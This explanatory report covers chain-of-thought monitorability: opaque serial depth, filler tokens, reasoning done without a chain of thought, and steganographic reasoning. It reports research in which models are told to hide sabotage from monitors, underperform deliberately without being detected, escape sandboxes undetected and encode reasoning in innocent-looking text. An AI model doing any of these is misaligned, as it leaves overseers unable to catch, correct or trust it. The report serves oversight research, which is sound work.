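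Because a gate takes at most two inputs, adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. Four numbers take two rounds, since the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. A thousand numbers take ten rounds.

Many circuits can compute the same function f, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth by the shallowest one:

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P)

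The number of gates in C can grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters in the network. Without this restriction, a fairly shallow circuit could compute any function by looking up the answer in a giant table of every possible input.

The last step is to mark some points in the computation as interpretable. In an ordinary chain of thought, these points are all the tokens the model reads or writes. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth needed to compute any interpretable point from the interpretable points before it. A model that writes 10,000 tokens therefore has no more opaque serial depth than a single forward pass at the same context length, because the depth count restarts at each token.

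Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and the hidden neurons then apply a ReLU.

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
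| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The first hidden layer needs no addition because there is only one input. If both hidden layers had eight neurons, the depth would rise only to 11, since adding eight numbers takes one more round than adding four. A third hidden layer of four neurons would instead raise it to 13. Adding layers increases depth much faster than widening them does.

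The same method works for Google's Gemma 3 models. The smallest, with about a billion parameters, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the latest 512 positions, and each of these layers adds 169 to the depth. The other four layers cover the whole context of T tokens, and each adds 151 + 2 log₂ T. Looking up the input token and computing the output scores add another 48. The total is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, which is 4,490 at the maximum context of 32,768 tokens.

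| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has roughly 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Context length affects depth even less, since doubling it adds just 8 to the smallest model's depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in a few seconds. It misses some shortcuts, so its figures for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than hand-calculated ones. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the program gave a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones, but the comparison doesn't separate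 the effect of the experts from that of having fewer layers, because their example had 28 and Gemma has 48. They also calculated the example's depth for a context of only 512 tokens.

### How depth grows in other architectures

Let L be the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the context, D the number of values in each hidden state and K the number of continuous thoughts. O( ) notation gives the rate at which depth grows, ignoring constant factors.

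| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| Recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
| Continuous thoughts, if uninterpretable | O(L K (log T + log D)) |

In a standard transformer, each layer adds up values across a hidden state of size D, which takes about log D rounds, and attention adds up values across a context of T positions, which takes about log T. A recurrent network passes a running state from each position to the next within the same layer. A path of computation can therefore reach later positions without moving to a higher layer, and the longest path crosses all T positions and all L layers. With continuous thoughts, all the layers run again for each thought with nothing readable in between, so K thoughts multiply the depth of one pass by K.

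With 48 layers, hidden states of 4,096 values and a context of 131,072 tokens, the base-2 logarithms of the last two numbers are 12 and 17, so the formula for the standard transformer gives 48 × (12 + 17) = 1,392. The result is about 1.57 million for the recurrent network and about 1.39 million for a transformer with 1,000 continuous thoughts. These figures are useful only for rough comparison because the formulas omit constants. Doubling the context would add 48 to the standard transformer's figure and double the recurrent network's.

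Sampling a token at every step doesn't by itself limit hidden serial computation, because a recurrent network can do this and still carry its hidden state forward. The limit holds only if the sampled tokens are the only way to pass a result to later steps without using up layers. The full-bandwidth transformer doesn't meet this condition, because it feeds back a hidden state alongside each token.

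Looped transformers need care for the same reason. Sheffield and colleagues note that running the entire stack k times before each token multiplies the depth by k, which may be a modest increase. But Geiping and colleagues also proposed sharing the cache between rounds, so that an early round at a new position can use the results of a late round at a previous one. A serial computation can then run through the rounds at one position, continue from an early round at the next, and run through the rounds again. Depth therefore grows in proportion to the number of tokens, even if each token gets only a few rounds.

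Some networks that run recurrently are shallower than they appear. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, normally carries a hidden state from token to token, but an equivalent calculation can process all the positions together with only logarithmic extra depth. Circuit depth depends on the function a network computes, so Mamba is only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer.

Memory can remove the limit. If a model stores vectors between conversations, then retrieves them, processes them further and stores the results, no bound based on L, T and D applies. Memories stored as readable text do not remove the limit.

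### A figure that companies can know before training

Sheffield and colleagues use a version of opaque serial depth, called NLS depth, that treats only natural-language-rooted outputs as interpretable. It also allows more powerful gates, which may compute any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, in a circuit of up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

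A model with 60 layers, hidden states of 8,192 values and a context of 131,072 tokens would have an NLS depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160.

For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues calculated a bound on depth of 1,954, less than half the earlier bound of 4,490. Their bound is lower because one of their gates can replace several simpler ones, so figures from the two definitions are not comparable. They suggest that a company with a secret architecture report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, after putting equal effort into tightening both bounds.

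Among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, NLS depth closely follows the number of layers. No open-weight model that reason in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly as the 0.26 power of the number of active parameters (those a model uses for one token), so models with ten times as many active parameters tend to be about 1.8 times as deep.

Sheffield and colleagues use this trend to estimate how fast depth will grow. If companies follow a standard rule for dividing training compute between model size and data, active parameters grow as the square root of training compute, and depth grows as about its eighth root. Training compute for leading models has risen about fivefold a year, which would multiply depth by 5^(1/8), or 1.22, each year and double it every three to four years. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take about 34 years, while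 switching to 1,000 continuous thoughts would produce the same increase at once.

Looping could produce smaller jumps in depth. OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models and still fit OpenAI's statement.

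Two open models are deeper than you would expect from their layer counts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small normalization procedure many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 to its depth. Each run of the procedure handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition. Kimi-K3 is deeper because it uses a form of attention that maintains a running state. The researchers find this somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from additional layers.

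NLS depth depends only on the architecture, the training recipe and how the company plans to run the model, so the company can calculate it and reject a design before paying for training. Later changes to the model's behavior through prompting or reinforcement learning don't affect NLS depth. But garbled reasoning still meets the criteria, so NLS depth can't replace tests of whether a monitor understands the text.

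### Hidden parallel work

All these bounds apply to the longest serial path and put no comparable limit on how many calculations run in parallel, within one position or across thousands. With a full context, Gemma 3 1B processes 32,768 positions through 26 layers at a depth of no more than 4,490. Sampled tokens therefore limit hidden serial computation, but the common claim that they limit hidden computation in general is too broad, because each additional token gives the model more room for parallel computation, regardless of the token's content.

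Filler tokens, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer, can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom because they are fixed in advance. But each dot takes up a position, and the model can use the hidden states there.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that an idealized transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of any length, using a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length. Each gate can take any number of inputs and checks whether enough of them are on.

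Their construction gives each combination of possibilities its own position. To check a statement about three items from a list of n, the model uses n³ filler tokens, one for every choice of three, and evaluates all the choices at once. A list of 100 items would take a million filler tokens but no more layers than a shorter list. If the model instead repeats its layers, and the number of rounds may grow as (log n)ᵈ, it can solve the problems in a larger class, TCᵈ, whose circuits may become deeper as the input grows.

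Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that this result doesn't depend on the type of attention or, given enough precision, on the size of the hidden states. It does depend on depth and numerical precision. If the number of bits per value stays fixed as inputs grow, the model can solve only problems in a smaller class, AC⁰, whose circuits have no gates for counting. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) likewise concludes that pause tokens allow more parallel computation but not more serial steps.

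Tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles is probably outside TC⁰, though this rests on unproven conjectures. Even so, working in parallel can make the task much shorter. Any two neighboring shuffles combine into one, so a model could combine 1,024 shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. A person would probably follow the shuffles one at a time and write down 1,024 steps. Each further round doubles the number of shuffles the model can handle, so 20 rounds would be enough for about a million. The number of steps in a person's solution is therefore a poor guide to how much a model would have to write, provided the model has learned the parallel method.

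### From toy models to frontier models

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use filler tokens, in this case dots, to solve a problem. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item was a short row of digits, added position by position, with only the last digit of each sum kept. On lists of 12 items, the model was always right when dots came before the answer. Without dots it scored 66%, close to chance, even after five times as many passes through the training data. In the method they describe, the model adds one pair of items at each dot, and the next layer looks for a third item that brings the total to zero.

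The model had trouble learning this. When Pfau and colleagues trained it only on examples with dots, accuracy on lists of 14 items stayed at about 71%, no better than with immediate answers. The model learned to use dots only when some training examples included a written solution whose steps could be done in parallel. Solutions whose later steps depended on earlier results did not help. Commercial models of the time, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, also gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. Pfau and colleagues concluded that current language models were unlikely to benefit, but that the architecture did not rule it out.

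More capable models have since started to benefit from filler tokens without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) cites tests by Ryan Greenblatt, who had models answer questions that require connecting several facts, without writing any reasoning. A filler sequence that counted to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-fact questions from 18% to 34%. Greenblatt also found gains in Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

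Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in two large open models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact and add a number | 54 → 72 | Not reported |
| Recall two facts and add them | 21 → 24 | 27 → 36 |
| Find a letter in the name of a city or element | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31 → 61 | 18 → 36 |

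Filler helped whether it was dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet, though scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet. Kimi K2.5, a newer model trained to reason, could also produce the filler itself, and did so in 71% of attempts when it was told not to reason in words and shown examples. On those attempts, 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

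To check whether the models were using the filler, Brauer and colleagues paired questions that required adding the same number to different facts. They replaced the cached states at the dots for one question with those from the other. With 100 dots, the answer to the other question rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible outputs, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

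The result on equations is compatible with the theory even though each equation depends on the one before, because the chains were short enough that the models sometimes solved them with no filler at all. In DeepSeek V3, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers with and without dots. The dots spread the calculation over more positions but did not return it to the first layer. When the model wrote its reasoning in text, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. This comparison covers one task and relies on averages over 500 problems per condition, but it fits the theory that filler helps a model use its depth better without adding to it.

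A monitor that reads only the dots gets no information about these values. Tools that examine the hidden states can reveal much more, at least in simple cases. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to list likely tokens at the filler positions, then had a second language model infer from them what the first had computed. Across the tasks and models, this identified the intermediate values for 82% to 94% of correctly answered problems. All the values were numbers or names, and no model was trying to hide them. Brauer and colleagues acknowledge that intentions, or computation disguised as harmless activity, could be much harder to read.

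### What a low depth can't rule out

Every published depth figure for a real model is an upper bound. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, so researchers construct one circuit and measure its depth. This errs on the side of safety, since the true depth can't exceed the bound. But a model with a higher bound than another may still have a lower true depth. Even the true minimum could be misleading, because a cleverly designed shallow circuit might match a model that actually reasons in many steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest considering only circuits that experts judge to be natural when making high-stakes decisions.

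NLS depth also doesn't measure ability. A randomly initialized network has the same bound as a trained network with the same architecture, and training can improve how a model uses its layers without adding any. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model to do several written steps inside one forward pass, which would shorten the text without changing NLS depth. Redwood Research therefore suggests that companies also measure what their models can do without a chain of thought.

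Sheffield and colleagues warn that a model with low NLS depth could learn skills by imitating a model with high NLS depth, including skills it could not have discovered while people monitored its text. They are especially concerned that it might learn to hide reasoning in its chain of thought. They want companies to disclose when they train on the outputs of models with high NLS depth.

Systems of many agents can also do a great deal of hidden work in parallel, which NLS depth doesn't measure. If the agents exchange only text, their combined depth is no greater than that of a single pass. If they exchange vectors, the depth is determined by the longest chain of exchanges, regardless of how many agents are working at once. Sheffield and colleagues propose also tracking the total number of arithmetic operations in any group of models connected by unreadable signals. A single recurrent model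 can have a similar total to an ordinary chain-of-thought model, since an ordinary pass over a long context already involves a huge amount of hidden computation, but a large group of agents exchanging vectors would have a much larger total.

A low depth helps only if dangerous tasks require many steps in sequence, which Korbak and colleagues left as an open question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a mathematical reason to think that planning does. If widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits can't solve planning problems in Markov decision processes, a standard model of making decisions over time. That result is about what happens as problems keep getting larger, so we can't use it to work out how long a plan a circuit of depth 4,490 could handle. Sheffield and colleagues expect that secretly setting up a rogue copy inside a company, or behaving well in training to gain power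 later, would take a lot of serial reasoning, because a model would have to develop a strategy and revise it. They accept that other harmful actions would not. For example, a coding agent that has just read a password could send it to an attacker without any planning.

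## How much current models do without writing it down

Opaque serial depth limits the serial work a model could do between tokens. How much it actually does depends on what it has learned, so evaluators stop the model from writing out its reasoning and see which problems it can still solve. The first half of Schulz's safety case depends on this ability, called the model's no-CoT capability.

### Time horizons without a chain of thought

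To test what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, evaluators switch reasoning off or tell the model to start with the answer, then grade the reply. They need problems with short answers, such as a number, because a model that has to write a proof can reason inside the proof.

Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, so evaluators often convert them into a time horizon, which expresses difficulty as the time a skilled person would need. METR popularized the method with software tasks. Evaluators estimate the human time t for each problem, then fit a curve to the model's successes and failures, typically

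P(t) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

where P(t) is the model's chance of solving the problem, β sets how sharply that chance falls as problems get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of four minutes and a β of 1 (invented figures), a model would solve 73% of two-minute problems and 27% of eight-minute ones.

A four-minute horizon doesn't mean the model carries out four minutes' worth of human steps. A person might spend most of that time on arithmetic that the model does in parallel, or on remembering a theorem that the model recalls at once. The measured horizon is also too long if the model memorized answers to test problems in its training data, and too short if the model fails on purpose.

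### Planning in hidden states

To compare current models with the architectural bound, researchers need a task in which they control the number of steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses networks with one starting point and several branches of equal length. Suppose one branch runs from S through A and B to C, another through D and E to F, and a third through G and H to I. Given the connections and the target F, the model has to name the first point after S on the branch that leads to F, which is D. All the branches look alike near S, so the model has to trace the whole route.

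Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of a single length and graded only the final answer. They credited a model with planning at a given length if it did statistically significantly better than random guessing for at least one number of branches. This standard is lenient because a model could meet it while getting many answers wrong.

| Model | How it learned the task | Longest branch |
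|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned on branches of one length | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off | Shown examples in the prompt | 7 |
| Best fine-tuned models | Fine-tuned on length 5, tested on longer branches | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the search | Shown the written steps in training | 20, the longest tried |

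Language models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing, yet models trained on five steps could handle up to eight. Evidently the models could carry out the longer search but couldn't discover it when trained on it directly. A model gets useful feedback only when the whole search succeeds, so it learns almost nothing from partial progress on a long branch. Xu and colleagues also cite Saparov and colleagues, who trained small transformers on a mixture of easy and hard problems and got nearly perfect planning over at least 15 steps in one forward pass.

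Both results fall well short of what the architecture allows. A model could cover a 32-step route in five rounds by combining steps in pairs, as in the shuffled cups example. But adding layers to the small transformer did not get it past its limit, and larger pretrained models mostly improved at handling more branches rather than longer ones.

Xu and colleagues argue that if similar limits hold for other kinds of reasoning, models may have to write out complex plans unless someone teaches them the hidden strategy. But ordinary training data contains easy and hard versions of many problems, so it resembles the mixture that produced 15 steps more than the single-length training. The experiments also suggest that models leave much of their depth unused. If so, a model could get much better at unwritten reasoning without any change to its architecture.

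### GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model used recurrent depth, according to an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that recurrent depth is commercially appealing because it lets a smaller, cheaper model do more in each pass, with less need to write out its reasoning. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that, if the report was accurate, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

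Jakub Pachocki replied within hours that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim takes the figure to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki's reply did not satisfy everyone, partly because some researchers think no company should give up any monitorability for performance.

OpenAI released Astra two days later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought. In one set of sabotage tests, Astra also used fewer reasoning tokens than Sol at every matching reasoning budget above zero.

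The system card includes results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI estimated Astra's no-CoT time horizon on math problems at 30.9 minutes, almost nine times Sol's 3.6 minutes. It had limited time for testing and warned that contamination, meaning test problems in the training data, might have inflated the estimate. It also could not complete its tests of how well monitors could follow Astra when the model worked as an agent.

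AISI published a broader study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra could solve problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes without writing out its working. No earlier model in the study had got beyond problems estimated at about six minutes.

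These results show that we can learn little about a model's behavior from an architectural bound. Sheffield and colleagues thought that Astra might be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, but its measured horizon grew far more than that. Depth and horizon needn't rise together, as the pairing method shows, and contamination could also explain part of the gap. Still, a company could truthfully report that depth had barely changed even though its model needed to write down much less of its reasoning.

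### What monitors missed

To test whether Astra could get past monitors, OpenAI instructed it to carry out sabotage during ordinary coding work and keep it hidden. Monitors that read only the chain of thought missed Astra's sabotage much more often than Sol's, especially when OpenAI set Astra to reason less. When Astra reasoned more, it was more likely to mention the sabotage. Monitors that also saw the model's actions caught nearly all of it, although OpenAI's production system sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team.

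In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. When the instructions didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was watching, without asking it to evade the monitor, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught fewer attacks. Some successful attacks contained no written reasoning, even at the highest reasoning setting. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack. Astra rarely attacked the decoy unless instructed to, so these results concern its ability to avoid detection more than its inclination to misbehave.

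Astra could also underperform deliberately, usually without being detected. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, it lowered its score when asked to. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect deliberate underperformance if Astra chose to hide it. This is a particular problem for no-CoT tests, which can support a safety case only if the model is trying to succeed.

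OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text (see the next section). It infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to harmful tasks that need no chain of thought. That doesn't quite follow, because the written reasoning a harmful task needs can all look innocent. A model might write at length about how a company's build system works, all of it relevant to its assigned job, and work out only the short harmful step in its hidden states. A model with a longer no-CoT horizon can work out a larger step this way.

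### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater capability. Tomek Korbak, who worked there at the time, said it came from a jump in intelligence, not from changes to the architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a more mixed account, in which OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing" for three reasons. Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning, and models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. The third reason is that models now reason between messages to people, other AIs and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training. This blurs the boundary meant to keep training pressure away from the chain of thought.

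Greenblatt and other critics suspect that architecture or training contributed more than OpenAI suggests. Greenblatt expected even limited recurrent depth to make Astra depend less on written reasoning. Other critics point out that the decline was larger than earlier trends implied.

OpenAI's own research also gives some grounds for suspicion. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reported that reinforcement learning had not meaningfully reduced monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI found that further training made models less able to control what they wrote in their reasoning. But in Astra, according to Korbak, this ability grew during reinforcement learning. Greater capability alone might explain the reversal if models begin to control their reasoning only above some level of skill, but a change in the training would be a simpler explanation.

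OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies the possible causes using two indirect measures, no-CoT capability (how well a model reasons without writing it down) and CoT controllability (how well it can control its chain of thought). Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

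Pretraining can increase no-CoT capability, as OpenAI says, and so can architecture, as its critics say. Either or both could therefore explain Astra's long horizon.

### Perplexity and unwritten reasoning

OpenAI's study judges the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens k₁, k₂, …, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σₜ log p(kₜ))

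where p(kₜ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4. Lower is better.

Lower perplexity should plausibly bring more unwritten reasoning, because people often write down a result without the working. If a training text reads "17 × 24 = 408", the model can't write out the multiplication before it predicts the answer, so unless it has memorized the product, it has to calculate it in hidden states. Pretraining therefore rewards hidden calculation directly, whereas in reinforcement learning with a chain of thought, the model can write as many steps as it needs.

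draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post from December, collects evidence that a base model's perplexity strongly predicts the no-CoT capability of the models that developers later build from it. Architectural changes such as looping can increase that capability further. The post argues that as long as companies keep improving perplexity, their models will get harder to monitor through the chain of thought.

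The correlation doesn't prove that better prediction is the cause. Successive models usually differ in size, architecture and data as well as in perplexity, and any of these could improve unwritten reasoning. Test problems that leaked into the training data could also raise no-CoT scores without improving the model's reasoning.

To isolate the effect of architecture, a company could train a looped model and an ordinary one on the same data until they reached the same perplexity, then compare their time horizons. If the looped model had a much longer horizon, better pretraining could not explain the difference. Running an already trained looped model for fewer rounds would take less compute, but the model might do badly only because it was never trained to run that way.

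Testing saved copies from different stages of Astra's training would help separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. If the base model already had a horizon of about 30 minutes, reinforcement learning could not have caused it. If the horizon grew mostly after pretraining, perplexity would be a poor explanation. Evaluators would need problems written after OpenAI finished collecting data to rule out memorized answers.

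The planning task of Xu and colleagues could also provide evidence. Extra serial depth should help mainly with longer branches, while earlier gains from scale mostly helped with more branches. If Astra could plan well beyond seven steps but handled no more branches than before, that would suggest the architecture was responsible, though the model could also have learned a more efficient search at the same depth.

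### What still passes through the tokens

Whatever the cause, Astra still samples ordinary tokens at every step, but it can now do more between them. In the earlier illustration, a task needed 100 operations in a row and the model could do ten in each pass, so it had to record its progress nine times before it answered. If it learned to do 50 per pass, it would have to do so only once. An overseer would see one halfway result, with 50 unseen operations on either side. A model that had been using only a fifth of its depth could learn to do this without any new layers.

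A company can keep the sampling step while a smaller share of the model's reasoning passes through it. A long chain of thought is less reassuring if the model could have solved the problem without it. To make a safety case, a developer needs to know whether the model still has to write out steps to do the specific dangerous task, and this can change with each new model.

Overseers then have to rely more on other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that companies commonly use one AI system to review both the actions and the reasoning of another. But AISI's results suggest that monitoring actions alone is also becoming less reliable. AISI researchers instructed models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that a pre-release version of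 Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped undetected from the weakest sandbox in 45% of its attempts. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

Mythos refused to try in 64% of runs, so the undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI's and OpenAI's findings both suggest that simple, quick misbehavior is now the hardest to catch.

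### Disclosing or capping unwritten reasoning

Astra's monitorability became public partly because OpenAI chose to report it. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki, with Korbak and colleagues, asked developers in 2025 to evaluate and report monitorability. Under a European Union code of practice, developers file such reports with the AI Office, which oversees these models.

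The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to agree on and publish standard evaluations of how clear, coherent and faithful a chain of thought is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks for four indicators: whether the reasoning reads naturally, whether it reflects what produced the answer, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the chain of thought helps them do so. Developers would also give outside researchers access to chains of thought. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four indicators.

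None of the four directly measures opaque depth or unwritten reasoning. Redwood Research's proposal covers both and would let outsiders check the depth figures. draganover wants every leading company to publish how its models' no-CoT time horizons change with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. If companies did this regularly, outsiders could see whether a new model was above the trend and ask what had changed. Outsiders can't check Pachocki's statement about Astra this way, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth.

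Some researchers want binding limits as well. Korbak has called for companies to jointly commit to never training large recurrent models that people can't monitor. OpenAI promises in the system card not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that alignment carries over to new situations, but it doesn't say what the limit is. Pachocki proposes mandatory safety standards for continued development, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

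A cap on opaque depth would be the easiest to apply, because a company can calculate depth before training. It would block a sudden move to long chains of continuous thoughts but do little to limit gradual improvement within existing architectures. A cap at twice GPT-4's depth would have permitted Astra.

A cap on the no-CoT time horizon would cover that kind of improvement, but evaluators could apply it only after the company had paid for at least part of the training. The cap would also give a company a reason not to look hard for a model's best performance, and OpenAI has shown that Astra can hide deliberate underperformance when told to. A horizon measured on math might also be weak evidence about sabotage, so evaluators would need to set separate limits for the dangerous tasks.

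## Whether reasoning can be concealed inside sampled text

A model can work out short steps in its hidden states but has to write something when a task needs more. Schulz's safety case assumes that a monitor will recognize dangerous reasoning once the model has to write it down. That assumption fails if the model can use steganographic reasoning, which is reasoning done inside text that appears to be about something else. Defenders of sampled tokens argue that each token leaves too little room for this.

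### How much a token can hide

Suppose a model has to report that a test failed because a server restarted. It could start the sentence with "The", "Because", "Our" or "A" without seeming odd to an overseer. If all four are equally acceptable, the choice can carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits of hidden information. After "17 × 4 =", any number other than "68" would be a visible mistake, so the choice of that token can't carry any hidden information.

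More generally, let M be the hidden content and k the next token. The information that k carries about M is

I(M; k) = H(k) − H(k | M)

The information about M that a token k can hide is H(k) − H(k | M). H(k) is the entropy of the token for a reader who knows the text so far but not M, and H(k | M) is the randomness that remains once M is fixed. Because H(k | M) can't be negative, a token can't hide more than H(k). If the text has to look ordinary, H(k) can't exceed the entropy of a uniform choice among the tokens an overseer would accept.

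Random sampling lowers the figure further. If the model gives the token that matches its hidden content a probability of 70% and each of the other three 10%, H(k | M) is about 1.36 bits, so the token carries only 0.64 of the 2 bits. To use all 2 bits, the model would have to make one token almost certain. Greedy decoding avoids this loss because it always outputs the most probable token.

If a model has an average of 1 bit of free choice per token (an invented figure), a 1,000-token chain of thought can conceal at most 1,000 bits. The largest hidden state described earlier occupies 131,072 bits, about 131 times as much, and a Coconut-style model passes on a new hidden state at every step.

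The average amount of information a model can hide in each token depends on the overseer. Most tokens in real chains of thought have little entropy, but that reflects how models usually write. An overseer who looks only for suspicious content would also accept many phrasings that the model rarely uses, so the model could hide more information than the low entropy suggests.

Even 1,000 bits can hold about 125 characters of plain text, such as a password and a short instruction. Reasoning may need less than that at each step. To track a ball under five cups, a model needs to carry forward only log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per move, so a hidden calculation could run for more than 400 moves within 1,000 bits. The bound rules out hidden reasoning with large intermediate results, but only experiments can show whether models can reason with small ones.

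### Rewriting the text

An overseer can narrow the channel further by having a second model paraphrase each step before the first model continues from it. The second model chooses its words without access to the hidden content, so anything encoded in the exact wording or formatting is lost. In the formula, H(k | M) rises to H(k), so the difference falls to zero.

Resampling a step from the original model is less reliable than having a second model paraphrase it. Resampling removes accidental patterns, but a model that hid content in the first version could hide it in the next one too, because the context that led to it is still there. The paraphrasing also has to happen while the model reasons, because by the time the log is finished, the model has already used the original text. The second model therefore has to write about as much text as the first.

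Paraphrasing preserves meaning, so it also preserves anything a model hides in its choice of what to say. If a model conveys information by the order in which it considers three suppliers, a faithful paraphrase will keep that order.

### Learning to reason under cover

In 2024, Mathew and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning against a monitor could teach models to pass hidden messages. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) found that supervising the chain of thought during training could lead a model to reason in a code. The model needed the coded text to solve its task and could apply the code to strings that were not in its training data.

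Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, argue that neither result amounts to steganographic reasoning, which requires a model to calculate step by step in text that looks innocent. A model that passes a hidden message only has to disguise a value it already has, while a model that reasons in an obvious code calculates step by step without disguising that it is doing so.

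Schulz and colleagues gave models an ordinary request to answer, a hidden calculation to carry out, such as tracking a ball under cups, and a rule for recording each intermediate value in the answer. They switched off the chain of thought and tested the visible answer instead, so that poor control over the chain of thought could not explain a failure. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated how suspicious each answer looked.

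Eight leading models were tested on whether they could conceal reasoning in their sampled text, given only instructions and examples. Several could hide values supplied in the prompt without looking suspicious, but almost none could do the same with values they had to calculate. They recorded the first few calculated values correctly and the rest no better than chance, probably because they had worked out the first few in their hidden states and were only writing them down.

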